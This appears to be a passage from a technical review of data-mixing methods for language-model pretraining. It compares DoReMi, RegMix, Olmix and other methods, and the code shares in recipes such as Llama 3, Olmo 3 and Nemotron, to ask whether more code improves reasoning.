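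Without the penalty, the solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted BPB, but the mixture found with λ = 0.05 produced a better billion-parameter model. Some of the predicted gain therefore came from noise in the proxies' results. RegMix's evaluation may have had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues noticed that RegMix used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting LightGBM and to measure its accuracy, which tends to make the reported accuracy too high.

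### Limits on repetition

A method that doesn't account for how much data exists can recommend more code than the developer has. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of data, including 50 billion tokens of code, and plans to train for a trillion tokens. A mixture with 40% code would need 400 billion tokens of it, so the run would go through the code eight times. With a limit of four passes, code could make up at most 20% of the mixture. In a run half as long, it could make up 40%.

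OlmixBase normally allows four passes over the data, in line with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that repeating text up to about four times did no measurable harm. The limit worked best when it applied only to the final optimisation and the proxies could train on any mixture. This gave a BPB of 0.765, compared with 0.786 when the limit also applied to the proxies' mixtures. When it applied only to the proxies' mixtures, the chosen mixture still repeated one domain five times.

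The limit on repeating data strongly affects the weight on programming text. In one test on the DCLM topics, Chen and colleagues relaxed it from two passes to three, four, five and then no limit. The weight on software-development pages rose at every step, while the weight on literature fell. They suggest that literature had mostly been supplying the share that more useful domains were too small to provide. Software-development pages naturally make up 4.5% of DCLM. In the planned run of 6 trillion tokens, their 223 billion tokens could supply at most 7% of the mixture with two passes and 15% with four.

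That test had no separate code domain, so these pages were the closest available substitute. A broad web domain can also contain a lot of programming text. DCLM's software-development pages contain more tokens than all of Stack-Edu, the 137-billion-token code collection that the team added later. If The Pile's web text had the same mix of topics, software-development pages would make up about 3% of DoReMi's best-known mixture, which is 71% web text, compared with 1.8% from GitHub.

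Longer runs make the limit tighter. Four passes over Stack-Edu can supply at most 55% of a run of 1 trillion tokens, but only 9% of a run of 6 trillion. For FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the maximum falls from 13.6% to 2.3%. Olmix's advantage over the natural distribution was about 12% with limits set for 1 trillion tokens and 7% with limits set for 6 trillion. A developer planning a very long run may therefore need to find more code to reach the best share of it in the mixture.

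These experiments don't show how repeating data affects a model. The test models trained on only 100 billion tokens, and even the mixture with the most Python used 7 billion tokens of it. Stack-Edu has 18 billion, so no Python had to be repeated.

### How much code the final mixtures contain

Developers usually add and revise datasets while building a model, and recalculating the mixture each time takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues simulated this process. They started with the DCLM topics, then added Stack-Edu, divided into 15 programming languages. They next added mathematics, papers, Wikipedia and text from science PDFs. After three more changes, there were 64 domains.

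Their shortcut is to keep the old proportions among unchanged domains and treat those domains as one. If three old domains had weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the new optimisation gives them 60% in total, their weights become 0.12, 0.18 and 0.3. Full reuse does this for every unchanged domain, while partial reuse also recomputes the weights of a few, such as software-development pages when code is added, because both kinds of data affect programming tasks.

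| Method | Proxy runs over all stages | Improvement in average BPB over the natural distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 832 | 12.2% |
| Partial reuse | 272 | 12.0% |
| Full reuse | 216 | 11.6% |
| Full recomputation with smaller swarms | 267 | 10.8% |

The best partial-reuse mixture reached the natural distribution's final BPB in 3.05 times fewer steps. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training the 272 proxies took about a quarter of the compute needed to train one of the billion-parameter models, and training the 832 proxies took about three quarters.

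Adding up the published weights for the 64 domains shows where the tokens went:

| Share of the mixture (%) | Natural | Full recomputation | Partial reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (DCLM) | 79.9 | 53.1 | 33.6 |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | 2.2 | 18.7 | 27.7 |
| FineMath | 0.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Science PDFs | 15.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Other papers and Wikipedia | 1.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

This is the opposite of DoReMi's result on The Pile. Web text loses between a third and more than half of its share, and code's share grows by a factor of 9 to 13. Part of the code share is Markdown, a documentation format, which makes up 2.9% of the first mixture and 8.5% of the second. Without Markdown, code makes up 15.8% of the first and 19.3% of the second. Separating Markdown from other code matters because Zhao, Fang and colleagues found that standalone programs did not help with mathematics, whereas explanatory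 text may.

The weight on software-development pages fell to 1.9% and 2.5%, below their natural share of 3.6%. Before Stack-Edu was added, loosening the repetition limit had always raised this weight. The most likely explanation is that these pages had been valuable mainly for programming tasks, and real code helped more with those tasks.

The exact share of code is much less certain than the direction of the change. Moving from one optimised mixture to the other would reassign 32% of the tokens, but the two methods' average improvements differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so many different mixtures seem to be about equally good. (The paper gives the distance between the two mixtures as 0.067, which doesn't match its published weights.)

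Some of the smaller weights look like noise. A domain can reach its repetition limit without being especially useful. Under partial reuse, PDFs about transportation, food, games and home hobbies all reached their limits, but full recomputation gave each of them less than its natural share. Python reached its limit under full recomputation, and FineMath did so in both mixtures, but this is only weak evidence that still more of each would help. The case for more code is stronger, because the total weight of code rose sharply in both mixtures.

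The baseline also makes the 12% gain look larger. Half of the 52 tasks involve programming or mathematics, but the baseline is the natural distribution, which has only 2.2% code and 0.5% FineMath. A developer who raised both by hand might get much of the same gain.

### What other recent methods optimise

Other recent methods support the idea that the target matters more than the optimiser. Yuan and colleagues tried to fix the unstable weights of methods such as DoReMi while keeping web text as the target. In their method, ByDoRe, a small network takes the current loss on each domain and outputs a probability distribution over mixtures, rather than adjusting one list of weights directly. The method trains the network to favour mixtures that lower the loss on held-out pages from Pile-CC, and uses the average mixture at the end. Using a distribution makes the weights less sensitive to a single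 noisy batch.

On 17 domains of The Pile, ByDoRe put 59% of the weight on Pile-CC and 31% on Wikipedia, leaving 10% for GitHub and 14 other domains together. The search took less than 1% of the compute that RegMix needed. Billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens had these average scores on 13 tasks:

| Mixture | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The Pile's hand-picked weights | 45.8 |
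| Pile-CC alone | 47.8 |
| DoReMi | 47.9 |
| RegMix | 48.2 |
| ByDoRe | 48.5 |

None of the tasks involves programming or mathematics. The optimiser used less compute and was more stable, but its objective favoured including code no more than RegMix's did.

Yuan and colleagues also tested training on only GitHub and the Enron emails, a small archive of company correspondence. RegMix's average fell to 33.2%, compared with 38.2% for DoReMi and 38.4% for ByDoRe. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss on the emails, which fell for the first 0.5 billion tokens and then rose, contrary to the usual scaling laws. Repetition is a likely cause of the rise, because the whole email collection has only about half a billion tokens at The Pile's average number of tokens per byte. None of the methods compared limits the number of passes over the data.

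Another approach changes how the data is divided into domains. WebOrganizer, by Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), supplied the 24 topics that Olmix used. It lets a developer add programming pages without adding celebrity news, which is impossible if the whole web is one domain. *CLIMB*, by Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), groups documents into clusters automatically. According to Chen and colleagues, it used 112 proxies with 350 million parameters for 21 domains, and fitted LightGBM to an overall average. In a clustered dataset, code has its own weight only if it forms a separate cluster. Otherwise, a developer has to look inside the clusters to find out how much code the mixture contains.

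UtiliMax chooses domain weights by balancing total usefulness against the risk of relying on too few domains, much as an investor balances expected return against the risk of holding too few shares. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues (a different team), UtiliMax estimates usefulness from a series of compute-intensive training experiments. A companion method, MEDU, instead uses existing language models to rate how useful each domain would be. Code can then gain weight if a model rates it as useful for reasoning, but that rating may repeat a common belief about code without testing it.

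The target can also be another model. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) sets weights that move a small model towards this target. It multiplies each domain's original weight by the exponential of the target model's advantage in predicting that domain, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose code has a weight of 0.1 and other text has 0.9, and the target model's advantage is 1 on code and 0.2 on other text. Code's new weight is 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9e^0.2), or about 0.20.

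This is close to DoReMi's update, with the target model in place of the reference model, but DoReMi's reference model has no special strength in code. One of the targets was CodeGemma-2B, a Google model specialised in programming, and the method brought a 124-million-parameter model closer to it than The Pile's original weights did. The same kind of rule can therefore favour code or web text, depending on the target model.

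The table lists the main results. Because the datasets differ, each weight is best compared with the share in the second column, which is the hand-picked default for The Pile and the natural share for Olmix.

| Method | Share of code before optimisation | Target | Resulting weight on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, 280M proxy | 4.3% | Largest excess loss over the domains | 1.8% |
| RegMix | 5.4% | Loss on Pile-CC | 0.0% |
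| ByDoRe | 5.4% | Loss on Pile-CC | Part of the 10% left for 15 domains |
| Olmix | 2.2% | Average BPB on 52 tasks | 18.7% or 27.7% |

### Direct comparisons with DoReMi

Olmix's experiments did not include DoReMi, so they don't show how much better models trained on Olmix's mixtures would be at programming or mathematics than models trained on DoReMi's. Yuan and colleagues included DoReMi in their experiments, but no programming or mathematics tasks.

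The most direct comparison is still in the UtiliMax and MEDU paper, where the better version of DoReMi did clearly worse than OLMo's sampling on MATH and MBPP. But OLMo's sampling did not come from a task-based optimiser.

A fair test would give DoReMi and OlmixBase the same domains, repetition limits and token budget, then compare billion-parameter models separately on programming, mathematics and question answering, because an average doesn't show which tasks improved. For example, if all tasks started at the same BPB, a 24% improvement on the 26 programming and mathematics tasks and no change on the rest would produce an average improvement of 12%.

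### How the list of tasks sets the value of code

A sceptic could reply that tuning on tasks only replaces a bias from the choice of training domains with one from the choice of tasks. Of the 52 tasks in Olmix, 19 are coding tasks, and 17 of these are versions of MBPP in different programming languages. Each version counts as much as the whole of HellaSwag, while MMLU's dozens of subjects enter as only four averages.

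Suppose, for example, that adding code lowers BPB by 0.05 on every programming task and raises it by 0.02 on every other task.

| How the tasks count | Programming tasks | Other tasks | Change in average BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every language separately | 19 | 33 | −0.006 |
| The 17 languages as one task | 3 | 33 | +0.014 |

The optimiser would add code with the first list and remove it with the second, although the model's abilities are the same in both cases. Fitting one formula per family, as in the earlier test, would not change this, because Chen and colleagues still weighted each family by its number of tasks.

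Counting languages separately is reasonable for a developer who wants a model that can program in all of them. But the resulting weight on code measures its value for programming. It isn't evidence that code improves reasoning in general, since the programming tasks alone could account for it.

The mathematics tasks are more relevant to reasoning, but BPB on a written solution measures reasoning only indirectly. Suppose a proxy model needs 160 bits to predict a 200-byte solution (0.80 BPB), and 6 of those bits are for the final answer. A model that becomes certain of the answer improves to 0.77. A model that instead gets 5% better at predicting the rest of the solution, perhaps because it has learned the notation, improves to 0.76 without being any more likely to find the answer.

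Small proxies make this problem worse. About 26 million of the 30 million parameters in Olmix's proxies are embeddings, leaving only a few million to process the text. Olmix's proxies, like RegMix's, would therefore miss any benefit of code that appears only in much larger models. Their correlation of 0.89 with billion-parameter models doesn't rule this out, because it was calculated from BPB at both sizes, not from the number of problems solved.

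Even so, using an explicit task list is an improvement, because a developer can read it, argue about it and add a missing ability. DoReMi offers no direct way to specify that reasoning matters. Because each task has its own formula, a researcher could also test how much of code's weight depends on the 19 programming tasks by leaving their formulas out of the average and solving for the mixture again, without training any new proxies. If code kept a weight well above its natural share, that would be good evidence that it helps with mathematics or question answering, at least as measured by BPB.

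### Overfitting to the tasks

Olmix's results don't measure how well its mixtures do on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues checked their formulas on held-out mixtures, but they chose and evaluated the mixtures on the same 52 tasks. They also used those tasks to select the type of formula, the strength of the penalty and how to apply the repetition limit. Each of these decisions could slightly favour the abilities those tasks test over others.

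The evidence from other studies is mixed but fairly encouraging. Belenki and colleagues' task-based mixture did well on tasks that were not used to choose it. The overfitting in Apple's study occurred when the data was matched to only ten benchmarks. Olmix's suite is much broader, and its penalty keeps the mixture from moving too far towards any group of tasks.

But neither of those studies tested whether a mixture tuned on programming and mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. The most useful held-out tasks for the dispute about code would need several steps but contain no programs or equations, like the box-tracking problems used by Kim and colleagues. An Olmix mixture that improved results on these tasks would support the claim that code helps reasoning in general. If it improved only programming and mathematics, its high weight on code would still suit a developer who wants those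 abilities, but would not show that DoReMi gives code too little weight for reasoning in general.

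## What the recipes of released models show

Developers who publish their mixtures give code about four to nine times the weight that DoReMi's best-known mixture gives GitHub. Most also put more code, mathematics or worked reasoning into the last part of training. These choices are weak evidence that code helps reasoning, because the developers would have included plenty of code anyway to produce models that can program.

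### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. About 50% of the mixture was general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code (about 2.7 trillion tokens) and 8% multilingual text.

Meta's team used a classifier to sort web pages by the kind of information they contain, and reduced the share of kinds that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. For each candidate mixture, they trained several small models and used them to predict how a large model would perform. They then trained a larger model on the chosen candidate and tested it on key benchmarks. Performance on tasks therefore influenced the choice of mixture, as it did in Olmix but not in DoReMi.

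The team also changed the mixture during the run, adding mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and reducing the share of sources that had turned out to be of lower quality.

### Open recipes from 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages. The team chose the share of each data source through ablations, which are test runs that change only one ingredient at a time. The test models were the same size as the final model and were trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens.

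For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used its OlmixBase algorithm to set the weights for 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team built the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture differently. To test a dataset, they typically continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of that dataset and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text. They then put the best datasets through five rounds of full-length trials.

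NVIDIA uses a simpler rule for its Nemotron models, weighting each source by its estimated quality. Sources of similar quality get similar weights, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses the Nano mixture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adapts it for a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens.

Two other teams built on NVIDIA's data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which has 31.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 26.7 trillion tokens. Its developers started from NVIDIA's recipe and adjusted it by judgement, mainly to include more German, so the similar shares of code in Soofi S and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano are not two independent findings. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them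 from NVIDIA's collection, with a mixture that changed on a schedule. It lists Korean, code and mathematics among its aims.

The table compares these recipes with the two best-known task-blind mixtures. For Llama 3, the second column covers general knowledge and the last column includes reasoning.

| Model and stage | Tokens (trillions) | Web text (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
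| DoReMi, 280M proxy | | 71 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| RegMix | | 87 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 15.6 | 50 | 17 | 25 |
| SmolLM3, stage 1 | 8 | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| SmolLM3, stage 2 | 2 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| SmolLM3, stage 3 | 1.1 | 63 | 24 | 13 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.9 | 76 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 19 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, phase 1 | | 51 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| Soofi S, phase 1 | 20 | 50 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
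| Soofi S, phase 2 | 6.6 | 36 | 16.3 | 5.2 |

Late stages are short, so their percentages affect the total mixture less. Across all the stages listed, code makes up about 7% of Olmo 3's tokens, 14% of SmolLM3's and 15% of Soofi S's.

Olmo 3 and Soofi S were both trained on more code than its natural share. Code makes up 1.5% of the data that the Olmo 3 team collected, and the model was trained on that code three times on average. The Soofi S team raised code from its natural share of 8.1% to 14.6% by choosing how many passes to make over each dataset, with two or three over code and none over 4.3 trillion tokens of medium-quality web text. DoReMi, by contrast, lowered code's share on The Pile.

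### What developers count as code

The gap between these recipes and DoReMi is smaller than it looks, because "code" covers different things. The Soofi S team published the size of every dataset, which makes it possible to split its 14.6%:

| Kind of code in phase 1 of Soofi S | Share of the mixture (%) |
|---|---|
| Code and related pages from Common Crawl | 5.6 |
| Synthetic code and discussions of code | 5.1 |
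| Other existing code | 4.0 |

The Pile's labels would put the first row under web text, and the second has no counterpart there. Only the last row resembles The Pile's GitHub domain, and at 4.0% it is close to the 4.3% in The Pile's default mixture. (The Soofi S percentages are approximate, because the token counts come from datasets that use different tokenisers.)

SmolLM3 counts StackExchange, GitHub issues and notebooks as code. The closest equivalent in DoReMi is GitHub and StackExchange combined, which make up 3.3% of the mixture, compared with 12% for code in SmolLM3's first stage. Llama 3's categories are based on content rather than source. Meta used classifiers to find pages in the web crawl that contained mathematical deduction or code mixed into prose, so some of Llama 3's code and reasoning data would probably count as web text in other recipes.

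Olmo 3's code share of 6.9% is the easiest to compare, since it consists of files from GitHub, and it is nearly four times DoReMi's. Olmo 3 also has programming text outside that 6.9%, because the mixing algorithm greatly increased the weight of web pages about software development.

These differences matter for the dispute about reasoning because any benefit from a recipe with 15% "code" could come from synthetic questions and answers about programs rather than from the programs themselves. Zhao, Fang and colleagues found no general benefit from standalone programs but suspected that explanatory material around code helps.

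### Why code and mathematics come late

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines mid-training as a stage in which a pretrained model continues training on a smaller, better data mixture while the learning rate falls. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Many developers keep it high for most of the run, then lower it at the end and change the data at about the same time. Hugging Face makes both changes in the last stage of SmolLM3's pretraining, but uses "mid-training" for two later stages, one on long documents and one on worked reasoning.

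Limited supply is one reason to wait until mid-training to raise the share of code. If code had made up 20% of the data throughout pretraining, Olmo 3 would have gone through its main code collection almost nine times. The same share of the 100-billion-token mid-training stage needs only about a seventh of the collection. The team kept small but valuable datasets for this stage because they would have little effect among trillions of other tokens.

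Another reason to keep question-and-answer data and other task-like text out of the first stage was that such text has a large effect on benchmark scores. Including it would have made it harder to tell whether the other sources were any good.

Code's share of the data doesn't always rise much in the late stage. In Soofi S, it rises by less than 2 percentage points, and the share of mathematical text falls slightly. Examples of instructions and answers, many of them about mathematics or programming, increase more, from 7% to 15%. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA reports that web text fell from about 49% to 38% when the second phase began.

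The timing of NVIDIA's second phase was partly accidental. Training of the Ultra model became unstable at around 16 trillion tokens, so the team went back to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion, began lowering the learning rate and cut the planned run to 20 trillion. The second phase therefore began after 75% of the tokens, compared with 80% in the Super model.

Developers can also use the last stage mainly for mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained mostly on web text and then on a mixture designed for mathematical skills. That second mixture's dedicated code source, CodeSearchNet, had only 1.8 million tokens.

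### Mathematics without much code

Because OLMo 2 used so little code, it makes a useful comparison. Its pretraining corpus includes 83 billion tokens of code from a collection called StarCoder. Olmo 3 trained on about 430 billion tokens of code. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta's Llama 3 family, would have seen about 2.7 trillion if its training was as long as the largest model's. The Olmo 3 team tested all three in the same way:

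| Model | GSM8K | Programming average | General question answering | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.1 | 10.4 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 21.2 | 73.1 | 63.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.5 | 30.7 | 72.5 | 63.5 |

OLMo 2 solved more of the primary-school maths problems in GSM8K than the Llama model, despite being far worse at programming. Evidently, a model can become good at such problems by training on mathematical text, with little code. The three models score almost the same on general question answering.

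The pattern is different on BBH, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench, where both models with more code scored at least 13 points higher than OLMo 2. We would expect this gap if code improved reasoning beyond mathematics. The Olmo 3 team kept BBH out of its development tests, so it could not have tuned the mixture to BBH.

The comparison can't establish that, because much else changed too. Olmo 3's mid-training included more than 3 million worked reasoning traces, and Llama 3 trained on far more text of every kind. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model in the same evaluation. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41.0 on programming, well above Olmo 3, but only 54.7 on BBH.

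### Whether late code makes up for a low share early

The best test would train two models with different shares of code early on, then give both the same code-rich final stage. Aryabumi and colleagues came close to this test at a small scale, and their text-only model finished 0.8 points behind the best one on reasoning. Developers of larger models have mostly kept the early mixture fixed and varied the final stage.

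The Olmo 3 team ran the most informative of these tests, in which they continued training on 100 billion tokens of three mixtures. The first left out code, mathematics and reasoning traces. The second left out question-answering and instruction data in favour of more technical material. The third was the final mixture, in which code, mathematics and reasoning traces made up nearly half of the tokens.

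| Test group | No code, mathematics or reasoning traces | Mostly technical | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Other multiple-choice questions | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| General question answering | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Programming | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling in missing code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

A stage less than 2% as long as pretraining made a difference of 30 points in mathematics and 19 in programming. For these abilities, late data can make up for much of what an earlier mixture lacked.

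Some of the gain reflects familiarity with the tests' format. The Olmo 3 team introduced exercises with missing code only in mid-training, which explains why the model without them scored close to zero. In another of their experiments, a model trained on chat data with special formatting markers scored 0 on GSM8K, down from 49, largely because it printed the markers and the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

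The first three rows concern general abilities. Giving nearly half of the tokens to technical data did not harm these abilities, but it brought no clear gain. Technical data may have improved general question answering just enough to make up for the text it displaced, or the model may have gained little from the extra question-answering text. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and because it groups code with mathematics and reasoning traces, it doesn't show the effect of code alone.

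Smaller tests by the same team suggest that reasoning traces might substitute for code. Adding synthetic traces to a 5-billion-token run raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, from 7.9 to 19.5. MMLU fell by 1.5 points. The traces covered mathematical problems and programming tasks such as debugging, so they included some code.

Data added late in training may matter less in very large models. Meta tried finishing the training of its models on practice questions from GSM8K and MATH. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but hardly changed those of the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta suggests that the larger model could already reason well enough without such practice. If the same holds for code, its share early in training might matter more in large models, because adding code later would help less, or it might matter less,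 because they need less help. The published recipes don't show which of these is true.

Other tests compare datasets rather than schedules. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 9 trillion tokens, then varied only the mathematical data in the second phase. This is a good way to find the best mathematical dataset, but it can't show whether the model should have been trained on that data earlier.

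The tests developers used to select code data also show what they wanted from it. The Olmo 3 team rewrote a large set of Python files to improve their quality, and reported that adding 5 billion tokens of them raised the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 5.0 points, while adding 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5. NVIDIA designed Nemotron 3 Ultra for agents that write code and carry out long tasks. A developer with these aims would include a lot of code even if it did not improve other kinds of reasoning.

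### How developers use mixing algorithms

Even the Olmo 3 team used an algorithm for only some of its mixing decisions. They set the weights in three rounds as new datasets became ready. When choosing between programming languages, they fixed the proportions at 75% web text and 25% code, and used the algorithm only to divide the code. It favoured Python over Java and Markdown. Within each web topic, they used a quality score to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times.

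They also dropped the algorithm's topic weights for web pages in mid-training. In tests, these weights did no better at that stage than the natural distribution, and they complicated the pipeline.

Code makes up 6.9% of Olmo 3's mixture, compared with 19% to 28% of the mixtures in the later Olmix experiments. The limited supply of code probably explains much of the difference. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, the Olmix mixtures would go through the code collection 8 to 12 times, whereas the team avoided more than about 4 to 7 passes over any domain. The 6.9% is therefore not an estimate of how much code would be best if there were no shortage.

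None of the developers discussed here reports using DoReMi's weights for a final mixture. The clearest case of a released model trained with them is nanotron's 2.5-billion-parameter Llama model, though its developer recommended DoReMi only as a quick starting point. Xie and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter models were research experiments.

Developers may have passed over DoReMi for reasons other than the amount of code in its mixtures. In the Olmix paper, Chen and colleagues explain why developers might prefer a swarm of small models. Swarms are generally considered simpler to implement, and earlier analysis had found flaws in how DoReMi and DoGE update their weights. Chen and colleagues also note that many developers still tune weights by hand or search through many training runs. Most published methods also assume a fixed list of domains, which real projects rarely have.

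Unlike the open projects, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the pretraining mixtures of their leading models, so nobody outside these companies can say how much code those models train on, or whether an algorithm chose the amount.
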